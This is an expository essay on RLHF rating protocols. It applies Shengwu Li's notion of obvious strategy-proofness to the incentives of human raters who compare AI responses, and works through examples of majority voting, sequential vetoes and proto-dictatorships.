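# Obvious strategy-proofness as a design criterion for rating protocols that train AI systems on human preferences

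## How human ratings train AI systems, and when honesty is an obvious choice

AI developers ask many people, called *raters*, to compare their systems' responses, and they train the systems on the raters' choices. A *comparison* is a question asking which of two responses is better. A *rating protocol* is the set of rules for who answers which questions, what each rater sees, and how the developer combines and pays for the answers. The protocol works only if raters report what they think, and they can have reasons not to. A paid worker may want to match the majority because agreement earns a bonus, and an expert may want to push the system toward a view they favour.

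Economists know this difficulty from auctions and school admissions. They call a set of rules *strategy-proof* when honesty never leaves a participant worse off than lying would, whatever the others do. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter property, *obvious strategy-proofness*, which requires that a participant can see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do. Nobody appears to have published work applying this property to rating protocols, so any extension from auctions to raters is reasoning rather than a reported result.

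### From one comparison to a trained system

A language model is first trained to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a model at this stage does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of Italy, it may produce another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists. Developers first correct this with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They usually then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on human comparisons of answers.

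Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A rater picks the polite response, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses.

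Developers have reasons to ask raters to choose between two answers instead of giving a mark out of ten or writing a model answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, points out that people can tell which of two answers is better well before they could write the better one, and that developers use preferences when no right answer exists, as when comparing two poems. Some rating screens offer a tie, while one early Anthropic screen had eight grades of preference and no tie. By Lambert's account, almost everyone reduces the response to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a rater who slightly preferred a polite email leaves the same record as one who found the curt alternative appalling.

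The next step turns these records into scores. Most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response has a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

If the polite email scores 2 and the curt one scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should choose the polite email. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent.

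Zeng and colleagues describe a model of rater behavior that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater perceives each response's score plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. The model therefore treats the 27 raters who choose the curt email as having drawn unusual disturbances. The formula has no term for a rater who preferred the polite email but chose the curt one on purpose.

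Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the developer trains a *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single number, whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the whole dataset. With the earlier scores of 2 and 1, an honest vote for the polite email adds 0.31 to the total, while a false vote for the curt email adds 1.31. Training adjusts the gap between the scores in proportion to how improbable the recorded choice was, which is 0.27 for the honest vote and 0.73 for the false one. At these scores, a false vote therefore narrows the gap almost three times as much as an honest vote widens it.

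One vote is still a small part of the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for a full project: 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, three raters for each pair of responses, two to five dollars per comparison, and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. A reward model trained on this data counts as good if it correctly predicts 68 to 75 percent of new choices.

Finally, the AI system itself changes. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, the algorithm could drag the system a long way from sensible language, so developers subtract a penalty. The quantity to maximise is

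average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and β sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution: the trained system should produce each response with a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose the two emails were the only possible responses and the starting model produced each half the time. With β at 1, the trained system would write the polite email 73 percent of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.5, that would rise to 88 percent. With β at 0.1, the odds of the polite email would be about 22,000 to 1, so a low β can turn a mild majority preference among raters into something the system almost always does.

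Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the system on the comparisons themselves, though it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Raters who notice how earlier answers changed the system could, in principle, adjust their later ones.

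### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of reward, and in many projects they are not the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two alternatives. A program can check the response, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, or an AI judge can score the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

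When a program can check a model's answers, developers may drop human preferences entirely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only automatic checks, because every training prompt allowed one and a separate reward model would only have added noise. AI judges are another alternative to human raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts them at about a tenth of the cost of human comparisons, with 85 to 90 percent agreement with people. Even a training stage labeled "RLHF" may involve no new human ratings. The one documented in *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and collected no human labels.

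Human comparisons are still used, usually late in training. NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), gives a detailed example. In the main stage, NVIDIA trained the model in 21 environments at once, covering areas such as mathematics, code, safety and chat. In the second stage, it gave the model software problems and ran tests on its solutions. A separate RLHF stage then aimed to improve how well the model follows instructions and the general quality of its interactions. NVIDIA trained the reward model for that stage on two existing collections of human preferences plus some newly gathered ones, and also used it during the main stage.

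Zeng and colleagues recall that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only on rule-based rewards, wrote poorly and mixed languages. To fix this, its developers used demonstrations and preferences in the final stages of training its successor. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe a growing reliance on RLHF because many realistic language tasks are hard to check automatically.

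It is harder to establish how much the leading closed models depend on raters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that crowd workers help to improve the models through "preference selection", among other tasks, but gives no numbers. Human comparisons probably supply a smaller share of the training signal than they did a few years ago, and that share probably comes from questions whose answers no program can check. Developers also have the most trouble telling a dishonest rating from an unusual taste on those questions.

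### Mechanisms and dominant strategies

The agreement rule in many preference datasets shows why a rater might think strategically. In the recipe from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, three raters judge each pair, and the developer discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. Two out of three is 67 percent, so only unanimous pairs remain. A rater's answer therefore determines whether a pair enters the dataset if the other two raters agree, but has no effect if they disagree. Because the effect of each answer depends on the others' answers, the protocol is a game in the economist's sense.

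Economists use the word *mechanism* for the rules of such a game, which turn people's reports or moves into an outcome. A *strategy* is one participant's complete plan for what to do at every point where they might have to act. A strategy is *dominant* when it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* when honest reporting is dominant for everyone in it. Nobody then gains by spying on the others or guessing their plans, and the designer can take the reports at face value.

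But this works only if people recognise a dominant strategy when they have one, and *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) collects evidence that many do not. The clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to hospital jobs is strategy-proof for all practical purposes, and it prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order. In one survey, 17 percent of applicants admitted submitting a different order. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23 percent of people who had recently gone through the match submitted false rankings. In Israel and Hungary, some students ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, which is hard to explain as anything except a mistake.

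Reassurance from the organiser does not settle the matter either, and participants who cannot check it themselves have some grounds for doubt. The same medical clearinghouse once told applicants that honesty was in their interest when, under its algorithm at the time, it was not. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions.

### The same bidder in two auctions

The standard example of this problem is a pair of auctions that are equivalent in theory. A bidder values an item at 40 dollars, so she gains 10 dollars if she wins it at a price of 30, loses 5 if she wins it at 45, and neither gains nor loses if someone else wins.

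In the first example, a *second-price sealed-bid auction*, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Our bidder can bid her true value of 40, or bid lower or higher. The table shows her gain in dollars, depending on her rivals' highest bid.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 35 | She bids 40 (honest) | She bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
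| 38 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the honest bid does at least as well as the others. Bidding 50 instead of 40 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 40 and 50, and then she wins at a higher price than she wants to pay. No other bid beats the honest one either, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

To see this, however, she has to read the table by rows, comparing her two options against one rival bid and then repeating this for the next. Economists call this *contingent reasoning*. If she knows only what each bid might lead to, she sees that bidding 40 may earn nothing, while bidding 50 wins more often and may earn 10 dollars, or even more if the rivals bid very low. She can't tell from this that bidding 50 is a mistake.

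In a *rising-price auction*, the price starts low and climbs, and each bidder either stays in or quits for good. The last bidder left wins at the current price. Say the price has reached 30, and our bidder's honest plan is to stay until 40 and then leave. If she follows it, she either wins at a price between 30 and 40 or wins nothing, so her worst result is zero. Quitting now guarantees her zero. She can therefore see, without predicting what her rivals will do, that staying in can't be worse than quitting.

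Once the price passes her value, quitting becomes the obvious choice. At 41, quitting gives her zero. If she stays, she can win only at a price above her value, so her best outcome is to lose, which also gives zero. Ties would complicate this argument, so Li avoids them by having the auctioneer go round the bidders in a fixed order, asking each to raise by a dollar or leave. The argument for staying at 30 assumes that she can count on herself to quit later, at 40. That takes a little planning but no guesswork about other people.

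The two auctions are equivalent in theory, because choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid, but people behave differently in them. In a 1987 laboratory experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, which Li describes, the final price matched the theoretical prediction in 76 percent of rising-price auctions and in at most 20 percent of sealed-bid ones. Thirty rounds of practice did not close the gap, and later experiments, including Li's own, found a difference in the same direction.

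### The definition of obvious dominance

To make the difference between the auctions exact, Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, for any deviation, at the first point where the two strategies differ, the best possible result of deviating is no better than the worst possible result of following the original strategy. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof when honest play is obviously dominant for every participant.

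In symbols, write S for participant i's honest strategy and S′ for some other strategy. Let I be an *earliest point of departure*, meaning a point that i can reach under either plan and at which the two plans choose different actions. Strictly speaking, I is an information set: it contains every history h of the game that looks the same to i at that moment. Write T for the strategies of all the other participants, c for the outcome of any chance events, and u for i's payoff given i's own preferences. Then S is obviously dominant if, for every S′ and every such I,

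sup u(h, S′, T, c) ≤ inf u(h, S, T, c),

where each side ranges over all h in I, all T and all c. The supremum (sup) is the best that deviation could bring, or the ceiling if no single case attains it. The infimum (inf) is the corresponding floor under honesty.

Obvious dominance requires the worst entry anywhere in the honest column to be at least as good as the best entry anywhere in the deviation's column, even if the two entries are in different rows. Ordinary dominance compares the columns one row at a time, holding the others' behaviour fixed. In the sealed auction, the deviation's best entry is at least 10 and honesty's worst is 0, so the condition for obvious dominance fails. In the rising-price auction, both are 0 at a price of 30 and again at 41, so it holds. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person unable to reason case by case can recognise it as dominant.

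Under ordinary dominance, a participant averages over random events. Under obvious dominance, she treats chance as she treats a rival's choices, comparing the best possible outcome of a deviation with the worst possible outcome of honesty. Suppose a rater works alone, and a fallible automatic checker pays a two-dollar bonus for nine in ten honest answers and one in ten misreports. (A *misreport* is an answer that deliberately differs from what the rater believes or prefers.) Honesty earns $1.80 on average and a misreport earns $0.20, so honesty is dominant for a rater who cares about average pay. But it isn't obviously dominant, even with no other raters involved, because an honest answer may earn nothing and a misreport may earn two dollars.

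Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof, and it resists collusion too: no group of participants can deviate together and all come out strictly ahead. Li proves this by supposing that such a group exists and considering the first member to depart from honest play. That member ends up strictly better off, so at that point some result of deviating beats some result of honesty, which the inequality rules out. This property is attractive when raters might confer, but it covers only what happens inside the mechanism, so it gives no protection if one rater pays another afterwards.

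Designers who want ordinary strategy-proofness need only consider mechanisms in which everyone reports their preferences at once, because any strategy-proof mechanism has an equivalent of that form. This simplification does not work for obvious strategy-proofness. Turning the rising-price auction into a single sealed report leaves the honest outcome unchanged, but honesty is no longer an obvious choice. Designers therefore also have to choose the order of the questions and what participants learn along the way.

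The idea has worked on a large scale. In a spectrum auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights, using a price that fell round by round. Software decided which offers to make by solving interference problems among up to 3,000 stations, and most bidders could not check it. They did not need to because, as Li explains, a station could see that it should stay in while the offer exceeded the value of its licence and quit once it no longer did, whatever the software was doing.

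Raters similarly cannot inspect how a developer fits its reward model. They are worse off in another respect, because they usually submit their answers without seeing anyone else's, as sealed bidders do, and they see no rising or falling price that makes the right move plain. The designer's question is whether some arrangement of questions, information and pay can make honest rating look best to a person who will not reason through the cases.

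## Describing a rating protocol as a game

A rating protocol can't be shown to be strategy-proof until its raters' preferences are specified, because strategy-proofness requires honesty to be best for the rater. A rule that makes honesty best for a rater who wants money may not do so for one who wants the AI system to behave differently. Li's formal set-up lists the participants, the possible outcomes and each participant's payoff function u before introducing a mechanism. In an auction, u is easy to guess because bidders want the item and want to keep their money, but it is much less clear what raters want.

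### A form to fill in

Li's proof about people who can't reason case by case also shows what a designer has to write down about a mechanism: the questions one participant might receive, the answers the rules allow, and the outcomes that might follow. The designer doesn't have to write down how the outcome depends on other people's unseen moves. With a few additions, this list becomes a form that a protocol designer can fill in, though Li didn't apply it to rating and that step is inference. The example below uses the two emails to the professor, one polite and one curt.

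| Entry | Example protocol |
|---|---|
| Who answers | Three contract workers |
| In what order | All at the same time |
| What they see | The student's question, both emails and the guidelines, but not one another's answers |
| Which answers the rules allow | "Polite" or "curt", with no ties and no skipping |
| What each answer can lead to | The developer marks the majority's choice as better. A rater whom both others contradict earns nothing; anyone else earns $3 |
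| What happens afterwards | The vendor drops raters whom the others contradict too often. The developer trains on the marked pair |
| What the rater cares about | (still blank) |

The "afterwards" entry matters because Li assumes that a mechanism describes the whole interaction between its participants, though designers will be tempted to keep the entry short. According to a footnote in his 2017 paper, this assumption means that one participant can't, for example, send another money or throw a brick through the other's window after the game. He warns that where such moves are possible, participants often have no dominant strategy, let alone an obviously dominant one.

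The vendor makes most of the moves that follow a rater's answer, such as reviewing the rater the following week, suspending them or inviting them to a better project. Suppose a platform pays $3 for any answer but drops people who disagree with the majority too often. The answer doesn't affect today's pay, but a rater who needs the job next month still has a reason to guess what the others will say. The designer can at least include such reviews in the game's description. Private deals between raters are harder to include, because the designer may never hear of them.

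### One protocol, three raters

Call the three raters Dana, Omar and Ruth, and suppose that all of them think the polite email is better.

Dana cares only about her pay. Her earnings depend on what Omar and Ruth choose.

| Omar and Ruth choose | Dana answers "polite" (honest) | Dana answers "curt" |
|---|---|---|
| Both polite | $3 | $0 |
| One each | $3 | $3 |
| Both curt | $0 | $3 |

If the other two agree on the curt email, honesty costs her the $3, so honesty is not even dominant. The payoffs in the table don't depend on her own opinion of the emails, so her best answer is whatever she expects the others to say.

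The simplest fix is to pay $3 for any answer and drop nobody. Every cell then contains $3, so the worst result of honesty equals the best result of a misreport, and honesty is obviously dominant. But so is answering "curt" every time. And if Dana counts her time, honesty is no longer dominant. At $15 an hour, five minutes of careful reading cost her $1.25, which leaves an honest answer worth $1.75, compared with $3 for a blind click. The last entry of the form therefore has to include effort as well as money.

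Omar doesn't need the money and cares only that the developer marks the polite email as better. He, Dana and Ruth in effect vote on the label, so his answer changes it only when Dana and Ruth disagree. In that case an honest answer gets him the label he wants, so honesty is a dominant strategy. He can't see this from the form alone, though, because either label can follow either answer.

Ruth cares how the trained system will behave, and she finds its emails too apologetic in general. Although she thinks the polite email is right for this student, she is tempted to choose the curt one to push the system toward brevity. Nobody can tell from this one comparison whether that would work, because her label goes into a reward model along with perhaps hundreds of thousands of others, some of them her own. A test for Ruth therefore has to cover her whole plan of answers and the method that turns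 all the comparisons into a trained system. It also has to allow for small gains, since a misreport might move the system slightly closer to what she wants, whereas Omar either gets his label or doesn't. A designer can therefore infer very little about Ruth from a proof that honesty is dominant for Omar.

Most raters probably have some mixture of the three motives. If a rater adds up the value of the money, the label and the system's behavior, the designer can test the motives one at a time. When honesty is obviously dominant for each motive alone, it is obviously dominant for the sum. This is because the worst total from honesty is at least the sum of the worst outcomes for each motive, and the best total from a misreport is at most the sum of the best outcomes for each motive. If honesty is not obviously dominant for one motive, whether it is for the sum depends on how much weight the rater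 gives that motive.

### What counts as a misreport

The example took "polite" as the honest answer because all three raters thought that email was better, but it left open whose standard they were judging by. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a developer can give its raters.

Raters who serve as an *extension* of the developer apply its judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They should answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them freely. Raters who serve as *evidence* tell the developer a fact it doesn't know, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or what a community thinks. Raters with *authority* decide the matter. Coyne compares a representative group of them to a "mini-legislature", whose choices give the developer a reason to act because of who made them, even if no correct answer exists.

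Coyne's subject is not strategic behavior, but a definition of a misreport follows from each role.

| Role | Typical question | Honest answer | Example of a misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | A best guess at the developer's choice | Substituting one's own taste |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | The rater's own belief | Repeating what the majority is likely to say |
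| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | A best estimate of other people's views | Passing off one's own reaction as theirs |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | What the rater wants the system to do | Choosing what the developer seems to want |

A developer can also learn about a community by treating the raters as a sample of it and asking how each of them reacts. A rater then answers honestly by reporting their own reaction.

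Whether a choice is a misreport depends on the rater's role. Suppose a rater likes the curt email but chooses the polite one because the guidelines favour courtesy. That is correct for a rater who acts as an extension of the developer, but it is a misreport for a member of a panel with the authority to decide how the system should behave. If Ruth is on such a panel, her interest in the system's behaviour is not a fault. She misreports only if she chooses an email that she doesn't want the system to write to this student, hoping to change something else.

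Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, to their own preferences, which makes the raters extensions of the researchers. Yet they instructed raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own view, and he suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters often agree so little. Until someone settles which question the raters are answering, there is no honest answer to compare a misreport with, so nobody can test the raters' incentives.

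The raters' role also limits which checks make sense. Coyne argues that comparing raters with answers the developer has fixed in advance suits extension, and that measuring agreement between raters suits extension or evidence about facts. Neither check suits a panel with authority or a survey of community opinion, where people may differ for good reasons. The example protocol withholds pay from a rater when both other raters contradict them, so it would penalize panel members for holding unusual views.

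Coyne recommends a different process for each kind of question. He would leave tone mostly to the developer, treat raters' answers as evidence on dosages and offensiveness, and give raters authority over whether a system should take a stance on a political controversy. A designer who follows this advice needs a separate form for each kind of question.

### What is known about contract workers

The evidence on raters' motives is strongest for contract workers, and it suggests that many of them resemble Dana. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Vendors had suspended 31 percent of respondents at some point, usually without pay, and only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely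 clear. These figures are a rough guide, because the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and the sample included jobs other than rating.

Unclear standards matter especially for obvious strategy-proofness. A worker who doesn't know what leads to suspension can't fill in the form's entry on the possible results of each answer. Even if the vendor's hidden rules reward honesty, the worker can't rule out that an honest answer would lead to suspension and a misreport wouldn't.

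Time limits also push workers toward blind clicks like Dana's. More than half of the workers given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. One worker at the vendor Telus described spending ten minutes on a video review and being paid for five. A former worker at another vendor, Outlier, described a non-specialist marking down an answer in the worker's own field, and said managers often advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work instead of appealing.

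Accounts differ on when platforms pay. Silva writes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that crowdwork platforms pay per task, and only if the client approves the work. ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says American platforms generally pay on submission, while Chinese ones often pay only after checking the work against preset standards. Practice probably varies by project, so a designer should fill in this entry from the contract.

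Payment on submission doesn't remove the risk either. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, quotes an Outlier worker in India who compared two models' answers. The worker had earned roughly $20 to $30 when the company suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and withheld the money. Access to work is itself valuable. Pulitzer Center (2025) found that many Mindrift workers waited weeks or months for a first task.

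According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents a public collection of comparisons, Scale AI's policy is to set pay by project, skill and regional living costs, list it openly and have trained specialists review disputes. This is more reassuring than the workers' accounts, which describe how some of them experienced such policies.

The most direct evidence of misreporting comes from *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling. It concludes that workers in insecure jobs often put complying with the client ahead of giving their honest views, to avoid financial penalties. The review looked for recurring themes, which can show that a pattern exists but not how many raters follow it. Coyne's distinction also limits this conclusion, because complying with the client is misreporting only when the client wanted the worker's own view.

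Some raters withhold effort without saying anything false. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked raters to reflect on how their social position shaped their judgments. Some reduced their effort because the task felt too personal, because they doubted that identity should matter, or because crowd work rewards speed over reflection.

The pressure on raters to agree with the developer varies between projects. Coyne reports that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI used 75 percent agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes work from the same year as InstructGPT in which Anthropic's researchers said they did not filter workers by agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed checks on their attention and the quality of their written reasons, so a rater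 with unusual but well-explained preferences was at less risk of removal.

### Experts, users and public panels

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes well-paid specialists working under strict non-disclosure agreements for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Besides judging responses, some write the scoring guides that developers use to train and evaluate models. Well-paid experts lose more if they are removed, which could make them more careful or more eager to please.

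Many experts also have a stake in the trained system. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers to train AI systems to do their own jobs. One video editor who rates clips for the company told a reporter, in a remark that Futurism repeats, that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 percent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Such workers might want the system to perform badly, but neither the joke nor the survey is evidence that anyone rates dishonestly for that reason.

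Ordinary users have different reasons. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users know their own questions best, but that nobody pays or obliges them to judge carefully, so some may click at random. Their model gives each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share p of people would prefer the first response, the user chooses it with probability

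1/2 + η × (p − 1/2).

With p at 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the first response 70 percent of the time, a half-attentive one 60 percent, and an inattentive one 50 percent. Because η can't fall below zero, the model can represent careless users but not users who choose the worse response on purpose. It therefore describes people like Ruth poorly, though it is reasonable for people who want to get back to their work.

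Ruth would most likely be on a public panel, since developers convene panels to let people influence the system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing representative groups the way some governments choose citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects elect representatives. Either method would give raters a recognised interest in the result. Little is known about how panel members would behave when rating AI responses.

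The evidence is thinnest on deliberate steering by any group. Theorists take the possibility seriously. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is about this problem, and in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) list resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved questions. But no published field study appears to have documented raters distorting their comparisons to change how a model behaves. Perhaps few people try, or developers can't distinguish those who do from people with unusual tastes.

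## Testing one comparison judged by several raters

Omar is the easiest of the three raters to test because he cares only about which email the developer marks as better. If we assume for now that Dana and Ruth share his motive, we can ignore pay and the trained system's later behavior. We can then apply Li's definition as a short procedure.

1. Write down the rater's honest plan and a dishonest alternative.
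2. Find the earliest question at which the two plans give different answers.
3. List everything that could follow the honest answer, allowing for any replies from the other raters and any random draws that are still possible. Note the result the rater likes least.
4. Make the same list for the dishonest answer, and note the result the rater likes most.
5. Honesty passes if its worst result is at least as good as the lie's best.

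The designer repeats this check for every dishonest plan, every rater and every opinion a rater might hold, and the protocol fails if any check fails. With one question and two possible answers, there is only one lie to check. The verdicts below are inferences from Li's theory, and the accuracy figures are worked examples.

### Majority voting

The example protocol follows the majority of three simultaneous answers. The table shows which email wins.

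| Dana and Ruth choose | Omar answers "polite" (honest) | Omar answers "curt" |
|---|---|---|
| Both polite | Polite | Polite |
| One each | Polite | Curt |
| Both curt | Curt | Curt |

Omar's answer changes the result only in the middle row, where honesty gets him the result he prefers, so honesty is dominant. But the test for obvious strategy-proofness compares honesty's worst result across all the rows with the lie's best. Honesty's worst result is "curt" and the lie's best is "polite", which Omar prefers, so majority voting is not obviously strategy-proof.

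This verdict may seem harsh, since most people can decide to vote for what they want without a table. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) suggest that the criterion may not precisely capture strategy-proofness that is easy to see. In their view, it excludes some auctions that look simple and admits some ways of matching people to houses that are hard to describe. Li's experiments used auctions and a game of picking prizes, so they don't show whether a majority vote confuses raters.

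Majority voting does meet a weaker standard. Economists call a rule *not obviously manipulable* if no lie gives a voter a better best result or a better worst result than honesty does. Omar's best result is "polite" whether or not he lies, and his worst is "curt" either way. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) proves that, with three or more voters, a rule meets this standard if it adopts an option whenever all voters but one rank it first, as majority voting does. Since honesty is also dominant here, the remaining danger is that a rater lies by mistake.

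### Asking the raters in turn

Letting bidders act one after another made the auction obviously strategy-proof, so a developer might try the same with raters. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) studies rules that consult groups of voters in a fixed order and adopt the choice of the first group whose members all agree. With three raters, the developer could ask Dana and Omar, and turn to Ruth only if they disagree. This gives the same label as a majority vote and is easy to explain.

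Suppose Dana answers first and Omar, who prefers the polite email, sees her answer. If she chose the polite email, he can settle the label by agreeing. If she chose the curt one, an honest "polite" may still lead to "curt", but lying would certainly lead there, so honesty passes the test. Ruth answers only when the other two disagree, and then she decides. Only Dana fails the test, because either email can still win whichever answer she gives.

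More raters have this problem on a larger panel. With five raters and three votes needed, the second rater can't settle the label either, and neither can the third if the first two disagreed.

### Why only proto-dictatorships pass

Bade and Gonczarowski showed that when there are two outcomes and either can happen, the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those they call *proto-dictatorships*. In a proto-dictatorship, participants move one after another, each at most once. Each can impose one particular outcome or pass, and some may be able to impose either outcome. If all the earlier participants pass, the last one chooses between the two.

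In an obviously strategy-proof protocol, any rater who answers while both labels are still possible must have at least one answer that settles the label immediately. She prefers one email or the other, so she needs only two answers, and giving one reveals everything relevant about her. If neither answer settled the label, either email could still win after each. The worst result of honesty would then be the email she likes less, and the best result of lying would be the one she prefers, which violates obvious strategy-proofness.

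Conversely, a rater with that power always meets the test. Suppose she can impose "curt". If she prefers the curt email, she gets it for certain by answering honestly. If she prefers the polite one, she loses nothing by passing, whatever later raters do, because the worst possible result is "curt", which she would certainly get by imposing it.

Hiding the raters' answers from one another doesn't let a designer escape this result. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that any obviously strategy-proof rule also works when participants move one at a time and see every earlier move, since more information only shortens the lists of possible results. Raters still don't have to see earlier answers, which they might copy, because a proto-dictatorship works just as well if each rater knows only what her own answer can impose.

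The theorem also excludes supermajority rules, which mark the polite email as better only if, say, four raters out of five choose it. No rater can impose "polite" alone, and imposing "curt" takes two objectors, so the first rater can't settle the result. The only exception is unanimity, under which a single objection is enough to impose "curt".

Every surviving design must give up something that majority voting offers. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* cites a theorem by Kenneth May, which implies that, when nobody is indifferent, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters and both options equally. Letting one rater decide alone treats the raters unequally, and a veto favors one label over the other.

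### The surviving designs and their accuracy

Suppose one email really is better, each rater recognizes it 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The simplest design that passes is to have one rater per comparison. Her answer is the label, so honesty gets her the email she prefers and lying gets her the other. Accuracy falls from 78.4 percent with a majority of three to 70 percent with one rater. The loss is smaller if raters share misunderstandings, because a majority corrects one rater's mistake only when the other two don't make it. One rater also costs a third as much as three, so the developer can spend the savings on more pairs.

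A lone rater who cares about the label also has more reason to be careful. Suppose careful reading raises Omar's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent. If he decides alone, the label is 20 percentage points more likely to be right. In a vote with two raters who are each right 70 percent of the time, his answer matters only when they split, which happens 42 percent of the time, so his effort adds 8.4 points. A specialist who is right at least 85 percent of the time produces more accurate labels alone than in a majority vote with two 70-percent raters.

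In a *sequential veto*, Dana, Omar and Ruth can each impose the label "curt" or pass, and the developer marks the polite email as better only if all three pass. When the polite email is better, the label is right only 34.3 percent of the time, because all three raters must recognize that it is better. When the curt email is better, the label is right 97.3 percent of the time. If the two cases are equally common, the label is right 65.8 percent of the time on average, less often than if the developer asked one rater.

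A veto makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. If one response states a drug dosage and the other refers the user to a pharmacist, a developer might let any one rater impose the referral. In the email example, the veto is as accurate as the majority when the curt email is better in 70 percent of pairs, and more accurate when that share is higher.

Mixing the powers works better. Dana can impose "polite" or pass. If she passes, Omar can impose "curt" or pass, and if he passes too, Ruth chooses. Of the eight combinations of opinions, only one gives a different label from a majority vote, when Dana alone prefers the polite email. The label is right 84.7 percent of the time when the polite email is better and 63.7 percent when the curt one is. The average of 74.2 percent recovers half of the accuracy the developer lost by abandoning majority vote. To avoid favoring polite emails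 throughout the dataset, the developer can change which label Dana can impose from pair to pair, as long as she knows which it is before she answers.

| Design | Obviously strategy-proof? | Correct labels | Raters needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with a third rater only after a split | No | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| One rater | Yes | 70.0% | 1 |
| Sequential veto | Yes | 65.8% | 1.79 |
| Mixed powers | Yes | 74.2% | 1.71 |

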